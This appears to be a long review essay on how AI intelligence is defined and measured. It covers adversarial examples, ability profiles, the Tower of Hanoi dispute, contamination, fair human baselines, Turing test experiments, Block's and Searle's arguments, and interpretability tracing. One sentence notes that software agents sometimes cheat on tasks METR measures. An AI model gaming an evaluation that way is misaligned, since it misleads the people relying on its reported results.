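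Many researchers concluded that such classifiers had never learned the concepts. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues compared them to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it. Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues offered a different explanation in 2019. They altered images so that a classifier would get them wrong, relabelled them with its wrong answers, and trained a new classifier on the result. Although the labels looked mistaken to a person, the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary images, so the patterns added to the images, though invisible to people, must carry real information about what is in a picture.

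Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a fooled classifier is responding consistently to features that people can't see. They compare its mistakes to optical illusions, which people don't treat as proof that humans lack general intelligence. One absurd mistake might show that a system was far less intelligent than humans if intelligence were a single quantity, but if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only a specific weakness.

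The comparison with illusions is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a system because of one failure, but the failures still matter. A driverless car that misreads a stop sign is wrong about the sign, even if it detected a real pattern. The comparison also doesn't settle how many blind spots a system can have before we should rate its intelligence lower. To decide that, we need to know how often the system fails in normal use. Adversarial examples don't show this, because attackers search for them deliberately.

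### Jagged abilities

AI systems can fail even when no one is trying to make them fail. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) in The Yale Review, describes systems that solve advanced mathematics problems and then fail at elementary ones. Mitchell writes that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but that this does not hold for AI.

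One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of which are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A model that subtracts them gets 185. Every model in the study did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Those models are now old, so the study demonstrates a type of failure but doesn't show how common it is in current systems.

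Mitchell's account is compatible with the strong correlations that Ilić and Gignac found, because those correlations describe how models compare with one another, while jaggedness is unevenness among a single model's abilities. Suppose that adding an irrelevant detail lowered every model's score by exactly 30 points. The correlation between the two versions of the test would be 1, because the gaps between models would not change. Yet every model would be much worse at a task that most people would find nearly the same.

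An overall index can therefore help people choose a model but be a poor guide to the mistakes that model will make. For example, a high rank is little help in deciding whether to let a system handle invoices unsupervised, because that decision depends on knowing about its mistakes.

### Predicting success from a profile

One way to anticipate a system's mistakes is to compare what a task demands with what the system can do, one ability at a time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this using 18 scales, with levels from 0 to 5 and above, for demands such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of natural science. A language model used written guidelines to rate 16,108 test questions on each scale. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away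 might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Some researchers measure a system's ability on a scale by examining how its success rate falls as the demand rises. Doing this for several abilities produces a profile that can be compared with the demands of a new question. In their illustration, a system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) is given a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). It will probably fail, because the question needs level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2. Comparing averages would predict success instead, because the system's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is only 1.25.

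Two of the 18 scales measure things that can distort a benchmark score. *Atypicality* is how unusual a question is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. *Volume* measures difficulty that comes only from combining many easy parts. Getting ten simple sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues also rate how hard each answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

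In tests on 15 language models, the method predicted results on individual questions well. Its advantage over other methods was largest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, where a benchmark average helps least. The ability profiles also showed that different changes to a model improved different abilities, which a single total score would hide. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while training models to write out their reasoning improved logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding of other people.

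The result doesn't show that a model contains 18 separate faculties. The scales were moderately correlated, and researchers chose them partly because people find them meaningful. Zhou and colleagues also compared their predictor mainly with methods that work from the text of a question, so it isn't clear how much less accurate it would be with a single good measure of difficulty instead of the 18 scales. *Scales++* (2025) also rates questions on 16 of the scales, but does so to choose a small part of a benchmark that can stand in for the whole, which saves computing time.

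### Realists and pluralists

People can accept all these results and still disagree about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of views, with realism at one end and pluralism at the other.

| | Intelligence realists | Intelligence pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | One universal process, which different systems carry out more or less well | Many different processes with no common measure |
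| How to study it | Look for general principles | Study each system in its own surroundings |
| Comparing systems | We can rank them by how closely they approach the ideal | A general ranking is impossible or meaningless |

Realists think that g reflects a real, unified capacity, while pluralists think it is at most a convenient summary. When a larger AI model improves on many benchmarks at once, realists interpret this as progress towards general intelligence, but pluralists interpret it only as progress on those benchmarks.

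The desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. That method would work badly in a forest, where an animal does better to remember landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best everywhere. Realists reply that the ant and the forest animal have different solutions to the same problem of finding a good path with uncertain information. Pluralists answer that "the same problem" is our description, and that the two animals face different problems because their bodies and surroundings differ.

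Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with pluralism. If we can judge each creature only by how well it copes with its own surroundings, every species that has survived counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes between them. Realism needs more evidence than a strong general factor, since Thomson's example produces one without any unified capacity.

Someone can also accept some of the three realist claims without accepting the others. For example, they can rank systems for a purpose without believing in a universal process, as Watt's customers did with engines and horses. Similarly, Dhar and colleagues argue that an engineer can try to build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without supposing that it needs a hidden quantity called "athletic intelligence". Chilson and Schwitzgebel also take an intermediate position, because they use one definition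 of intelligence for all systems but deny that it yields a single scale.

### Are people generalists?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, dispute an assumption behind most of this debate, that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as seeing, moving and planning, and that we mistake these skills for general intelligence because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily. On this view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

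Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that no finite system can be good at everything, but the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

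We learn little about a system from what it could do in principle. A person with enough paper could work through a chess program by hand and play its moves. But a modern processor core performs about three billion steps a second, and a person doing one step a second would need about 95 years to match one second of its work.

Their own standard has the opposite fault. Every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so by this test nothing is general, and the word can't distinguish a person from Deep Blue. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people have a low ceiling at chess, but not that people are narrow. People didn't evolve to play chess, so their ability to learn it, along with surgery, tax law and the violin, is evidence of considerable breadth. Generality is better understood as a matter of degree, and people have much more of it than any other animal.

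Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will win, because effort put into one task is not available for another. The positive correlations between models' abilities don't refute this. A company with a bigger computing budget can improve all of a model's abilities at once, but it still has to choose how to divide that budget among them. Similarly, rich households spend more than poor ones on both food and travel, but each household has to choose how much to spend on each.

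Instead of AGI, they propose aiming for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's view, though someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

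## How to compare machines and people fairly

Every account of intelligence discussed so far depends on test scores at some point, and a score is a good guide to ability only if we know what else affected it. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the harness, so at least one of its scores is a poor guide to what the model can do. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had the same problem, and they deal with it by distinguishing competence from performance, as the linguist Noam Chomsky did in 1965.

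### Competence and performance

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success for a task, and *competence* as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition assumes that a machine knows things as people do. Good performance can occur without competence, and competence without good performance. For example, a student can do well in an exam by cheating, or know the subject but panic and fail.

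The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should take the same care in judging machines as they already take with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But in puppet shows where some objects rest on a surface and others float, they stare longer at the floating ones. Apparently they expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

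Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

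Successes need the same scrutiny, because they can come from shortcuts. Many image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs will label a cat as an elephant if its outline is filled with the texture of elephant skin, so they evidently rely on texture. Firestone reports that such networks can learn to use shape instead, and did so when researchers trained them on images in which texture did not help identify the object. Software agents can also take shortcuts, so METR, which measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, has to decide how to count runs in which an agent cheats.

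### Errors in both directions

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With seven disks, this takes at least 127 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows an attempt by a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which wrote a numbered list of steps. Its 23rd move was illegal, but it continued to number 63, where it wrote that all the disks had reached the target peg.

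*Anthropomorphism* is the mistake of attributing human abilities to a machine without enough evidence. For example, someone who skims a model's fluent answer to a puzzle might think the model had solved it. Fluent text encourages this mistake because a person who writes such text has usually followed the argument. Anthropomorphism can also affect which tests researchers choose. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) identifies five anthropomorphic assumptions in research on language models, including the assumption that benchmarks designed for people are the right way to evaluate the models.

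The opposite mistake is *anthropocentric bias*, which is holding machines to human standards without justifying those standards. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of it. *Auxiliary oversight* means treating every failure as proof that an ability is missing, when something else may have caused it:

- The test may demand an extra skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences than when a prompt asked which was better English. Answering questions about grammar is a different skill from following it.
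- The system may get too little computation. One experimental model had to work out whether someone needed larger jars because the jars or the glow sticks were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and "glow sticks" after more.
- Other processes may interfere. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, can develop a general method and still get new sums wrong until further training removes the answers they had memorised.

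*Mechanistic chauvinism* means assuming that a machine lacks an ability because it works differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf focus instead on how general the machine's method is. A table of every sum of two whole numbers below 1,000 would have a million entries but no answer for 1,000 + 1. A network with a procedure that works for any numbers can add, even if no person adds that way.

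People can also compare machines with an idealised human. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this *anthropofabulation*, and in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* he complains that critics rarely question how the human side of the comparison was chosen and scored. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives grammar tests as a possible example, since researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with competence, but dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

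But any failure can be blamed on the test, so that explanation is worth believing only if performance improves when the supposed obstacle is removed, or if there is other evidence that the obstacle was the cause. In a 2018 study that Firestone discusses, researchers trained image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. The researchers had ruled out differences in sharpness of vision, people and networks had the same two possible answers, and nobody had tailored the images to people, so Firestone concludes that those networks really did lack the ability.

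### Help with nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns come between them. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and his colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Andrew Lampinen noticed the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given nothing to show what the task was. When he put a few examples in the models' prompts in 2023, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

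The examples probably helped the models by making the task clear, since a few examples can hardly teach English grammar. They might also have taught the models a trick for this test, but the people's training could have done the same. The original gap between models and people was therefore poor evidence that the models lacked the ability. The new results don't show that models are better than people at the deepest sentences, because no people tried those.

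### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* how ordinary and reasoning models did on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored close to zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote out less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were well within their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

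Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the tests:

- The number of moves roughly doubles with each extra disk, so the answers become enormous. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short.
- In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and room for three people in the boat, there is no solution, yet models got no credit on these puzzles.
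- When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, their accuracy was very high. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

The limit on output explains little of the collapse. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so the 255 moves needed for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and the main models Apple tested could produce up to 64,000. He concedes that scores collapsed well before the limit and suggests that models stop before they have to. Shojaee and colleagues reply that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Stopping early does not explain an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested models on up to eight disks, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and found that no answer was cut off.

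Accumulated slips are a more plausible cause. If each token is right with probability p, the chance that all T tokens are right is p^T. Here is what that formula gives for the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list at 99.9% accuracy per token | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.004% | 36% |
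| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |

A model that makes one slip per thousand tokens would therefore seem to lose the ability at around eight disks, even though its accuracy at each step stayed the same. But a constant slip rate does not explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th move with twelve. At a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both.

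Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness caused the collapse by making one model, DeepSeek-R1, always choose its most probable token. It still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky token choices as the cause, but a model can also make slips without any randomness.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Short answers remove the problem of length, but the model has to get the same total number of moves right, so slips still accumulate. *LEAD* (2026) has the model give the position after every move, which lets researchers distinguish choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

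Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models they tested mostly failed even with three pairs and a two-person boat, which takes 11 moves. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini had little trouble with that version, so the failure seems specific to certain models. Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. This is long but easy, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same steps can be repeated. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

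The two sides also disagree about whether a model should be allowed to answer with a program. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test the models' own understanding, as a maths teacher might ban software that does integration. They add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. That weakens Lawsen's result, because reproducing a textbook program may take little reasoning. But following a known rule for 255 moves takes accuracy more than ingenuity, so the original test doesn't isolate reasoning either. Shojaee and colleagues also give no human scores for the puzzles. Many people would make a mistake writing out 255 moves without disks to look at, and we don't usually conclude from such mistakes that people can't reason. The models in this dispute are also now old, so current models may score differently.

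### Contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their solutions in a system's training data. It can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. Evaluators can check for it by testing the system on *held-out* items, which the developer has never had access to, or on items written after the system's training ended.

New questions may be harder than old ones, so the check also needs a comparison with people. Suppose a model's score falls from 90% on last year's exam to 70% on this year's, while the average human score rises from 60% to 64%. The new exam was apparently no harder, so memory probably helped the model on the old one. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, than on the 2024 papers, although people did better. They call this only a possible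 sign of contamination. Different students sat the exam each year, and a change in topics could have suited people better than models.

Testers can also alter familiar items while keeping the solution method the same. One familiar kind of puzzle changes ABC to ABE and asks for the same change to MNO. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Taylor Webb and his colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat people on puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used a shuffled alphabet, and the models' scores fell. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new version required counting places in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly without a program to help. Testers could settle this by also asking which letter comes two places after a given one in the shuffled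 alphabet. If a model gets this right but still fails the analogies, counting doesn't explain the failure.

As with the ARC grid puzzles, held-out items prevent a model from recalling specific answers, but not from using a familiar method. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination, but they suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which might be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. Burnell and colleagues warn against tests for which a system has already seen the solutions or the strategies.

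### Which people?

A machine can beat people because it is good or because the people did badly. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study that put 195 questions from a medical forum on Reddit to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78% of the model's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the replies doctors had posted on the forum. The result is much better evidence about the quality of advice on Reddit than about what a doctor could do with enough time and the patient in the room.

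The right comparison group depends on the claim. To find out whether a system has the usual range of human abilities, we need a broad sample of adults. Burnell and colleagues propose such a sample, but require a secondary education because real work draws on knowledge that people mostly acquire that way. To find out whether a system could replace a tax adviser, we need tax advisers working as they normally do. To find out whether a system has passed the limits of human ability, we need experts at their best, and perhaps teams of them, because people do much of their hardest work together.

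A group can do far better than its typical member, which is why ARC Prize can say that humans solve 100% of its games. Suppose ten people each have a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that rigorous comparisons on the same task help support accurate claims about machines.

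### Time, attempts and tools

A model that gets ten tries at a problem, and is credited with solving it if any of them is right, has the same advantage as the ten people. This scoring is fair if a program can pick out the right answer, as it can with some code, but misleading if the user would have to guess which answer to trust. A fair test gives people and machines the same number of attempts and the same feedback between attempts.

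Equal time is harder to define. A model can write thousands of words while a person reads the question, so giving both the same number of seconds would favour the model, but giving both the same number of words might favour the person. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a reasoning model with a small token allowance is like a student who fails a problem in their head but may solve it with pen and paper. To compare the best that each can do, testers can keep increasing the allowance until scores stop rising. A comparison of usefulness also has to include time and cost.

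Testing machines and people under identical conditions is not always fair. Firestone notes that nobody would compare how rats and people learn from rewards by paying both in dollars. In one study, people could recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy dropped abruptly when the piece got slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same pieces fell gradually, and the researchers inferred that networks recognise objects in a fundamentally different way from people. But the pieces had been selected through experiments on people. When another team selected pieces by testing a network, the network's accuracy also dropped abruptly.

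### The model or the whole system?

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how a system's components work, and the components may be impossible to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has different parts that work together.

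Burnell and colleagues also raise the main objection to counting the harness. If it counts, the same model becomes more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, which is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A system that looks up historical dates on the internet shows that it can search, but not that it remembers any history. Burnell and colleagues offer no general solution beyond their rule that people and machines get the same tools.

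One way to measure how much a tool contributes is to give it to several test-takers. A calculator brings almost everyone to the same standard in long division because it does the division for them. Pen and paper help mainly those who already know the method. Similarly, if a harness raises weak and strong models to the same high score, the ability probably lies in the harness. If it helps only strong models, it more likely lets them use an ability they already had. A company choosing a product can rely on the score for the whole system, but a claim about a model needs results with and without the main parts of the harness.

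### What a comparison has to state

Aguilera Briones counts access and effort among the conditions that claims about AGI tend to leave out. The fuller list below uses the details of Apple's Tower of Hanoi test as an example.

| What to state | Apple's test |
|---|---|
| The ability claimed, and what else the task demands | General problem-solving; the task also demands long, exact record-keeping |
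| The model and harness | Reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, without tools |
| Instructions and examples | The rules and a solved puzzle with three disks; in one version, the solution method too |
| Limits and attempts | Up to 64,000 tokens for the main models; 25 samples for each model and size |
| Scoring | Every move must be legal and the final position correct, but extra moves are allowed |
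| Likely familiarity | The puzzle and its solution are well known |
| Other explanations tested | Output length, random choice of tokens, not knowing the method |
| The people, and their conditions | None |

These details support the claim that several reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure without tools. To show that the models were worse at this than people, Apple's researchers would have had to give people the same puzzles.

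## Whether intelligent behaviour is enough

Suppose a machine did well on every fair test anyone could devise. Some people would call it intelligent straight away, and others would first want to know how it produced its answers.

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated intelligent behaviour as enough. He replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too unclear to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version now known as the *Turing test*, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine, and both try to pass as the human. Turing thought that if interrogators cannot tell them apart, we have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine.

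*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure of fooling 30% of interrogators for five minutes comes from a prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000, which was separate from the Turing test. Many people mistake it for the test's pass mark.

### How GPT-4.5 beat real people

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment first reported in 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the person being questioned.

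Each language model's prompt included instructions to pass as human in a Turing test, along with recent news and facts the participants would know. A longer *persona* prompt added a character to play, a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that picks out keywords and returns stock replies. If someone types a sentence containing "father", ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father.

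| AI system | Chosen as human by undergraduates | By online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In one sense the machine was therefore distinguishable, because someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people also seem more human than others, and that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

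Five minutes is short, and the typical conversation had only eight messages. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes ten games without a time limit in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 nine times, but ten games with an older model are weak evidence. Jones and Bergen have since run 396 games of 15 minutes each. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Nobody has repeated the experiment with expert interrogators, rewards for correct verdicts or practice with feedback, any of which might help people spot the machine.

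Comparing ELIZA with GPT-4o gives the best evidence about what the test measures. GPT-4o could write programs and translate between dozens of languages, yet it did no better than ELIZA, a keyword program. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators were often right when they took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems. Bergen adds, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how, since they needed the persona prompt.

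A tougher interrogator would learn more. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for missing abilities. Turing compared his game to an oral exam, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion", though even the best examiner can judge only by the answers.

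### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no set of answers could be enough for intelligence. He first strengthened the view he opposed, so that its definition of intelligence no longer depended on an interrogator who might be gullible. The revised definition says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" so that a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, would still count as intelligent.

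He then described a machine. Anyone typing for an hour can produce only a finite number of different conversations, so a huge team could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The argument has these steps:

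1. If the capacity to reply sensibly were enough for intelligence, everything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The lookup machine has the capacity for any conversation up to an hour long, and a bigger list would cover any longer limit.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore the capacity is not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

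The argument depends mostly on its third step. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every good line it prints. If it makes a clever pun, whoever put the pun on the list deserves the credit. He compares the machine to someone who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but once we know the method, we can't judge the copier's chess ability from them.

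Block allows that an intelligent machine might work differently from us. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films as we enjoy theirs, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason, and Millière and Rathkopf say much the same about machines. Block's argument rules out only one way of producing replies.

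If the argument is sound, it also counts against the Legg-Hutter measure. That measure defines an agent as a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and a complete table is such a rule. A table that gives the same actions as a person would therefore get the same score. Chollet's measure is less vulnerable to the argument, because it treats everything in the table as prior knowledge.

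### More entries than atoms

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a conversation can continue in b sensible ways at each of n steps, the complete list has b^n conversations. With ten continuations at each of 1,000 steps, that is 10^1000 conversations. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, they could not hold the complete list for conversations of more than 80 steps.

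Block considers a similar calculation, in which there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, a number he calls arbitrary, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The list then has 10^1500 entries. He also describes a version that stores one reply to each possible remark instead of every sensible reply. The total then depends only on the interrogator's 50 sentences and falls to 10^750, which is still far too many to store.

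Whether this answers the argument depends on the claim one is defending. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity for sensible replies, Block can refute the definition with a counterexample that is only imaginable. A definition of "bachelor" that included married men would be wrong even if no married man existed. But someone who treats behaviour as *evidence* of intelligence can accept everything Block says. In our universe, a machine that keeps replying sensibly through a long and varied conversation can't be using a complete table, so it must have some more compact method.

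One might try to put this into the definition by requiring sensible replies without an exploding search. Block answers that doing so concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside. He also imagines a computer that produces your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It needs no enormous table, but he thinks it would not be intelligent either. This example is less persuasive than the first, because the calculation would reproduce every step your brain goes through when you think.

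The same arithmetic applies to language models. If we count a token as a word, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would make at most 1.8 trillion sentences of 20 words, less than 0.2% of Block's 10^15 meaningful sentences. There are 10^30 possible pairs of such sentences, and the training text can contain practically none of them. So a model that sensibly answers a newly written two-sentence question has rarely seen that question before.

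This rules out a table of whole conversations but not a smaller system that mixes stored fragments and tricks. Block himself suggests combining a modest table with rules like ELIZA's, since ordinary people also misread questions and wander off the subject. Such a system might well get through five minutes of small talk. It would have more trouble finding the fault in the hotel's booking program, because that depended on the result of a test nobody had run before.

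### The Chinese room

John Searle made a broader argument in 1980. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he assembles replies by following the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters. His replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so he would pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding a word of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rule, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

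Block's argument is about one very crude process, and he allows that a machine with real methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent. Searle's argument is about every program, however sophisticated, so his conclusion is harder to establish.

According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. The understanding belongs to Searle, the rulebook and the notes together, just as a person can understand English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head while walking outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

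Defenders of the systems reply say that his head would then contain two sets of abilities with little connection between them. He says no when asked in English whether he understands Chinese, but gives a fluent yes when asked in Chinese. His English answer is no better evidence about the whole than his Chinese one. This seems a good answer to the claim that the system *cannot* understand, since a whole often has properties that its parts lack, but it does not show that the system does understand.

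The argument bears much more on understanding than on intelligence. Someone outside could pass in a difficult mathematical problem and get back a correct proof, so the room can achieve, very slowly, goals that would take a person considerable ability. Searle accepts this but denies that the characters mean anything to the system. Some philosophers would say they mean nothing to it because nothing connects its symbols to things. One can agree with Searle about meaning and still call the room intelligent.

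The rulebook's contents also matter, but Searle's story doesn't distinguish between two kinds of rulebook. If the rulebook is Block's list of conversations, the room merely retrieves other people's lines. If it contains general procedures for doing arithmetic, keeping track of who said what and testing a hypothesis, following it involves the kind of processing that Block found missing.

### Planned rhymes and a sum

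Which kind of rulebook a model resembles is partly an empirical question. It also matters in practice, because two processes can give the same answers on a test and different answers elsewhere. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. However, the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions more often included one.

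In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced parts of the computation in one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The numbers inside a network are hard to interpret because each usually contributes to many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the first using *features*, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as rabbits or numbers ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which, then altered the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

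Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a next line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before the model produced the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted features for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. So although the model produces one token at a time, it had selected a likely ending in advance and wrote towards it.

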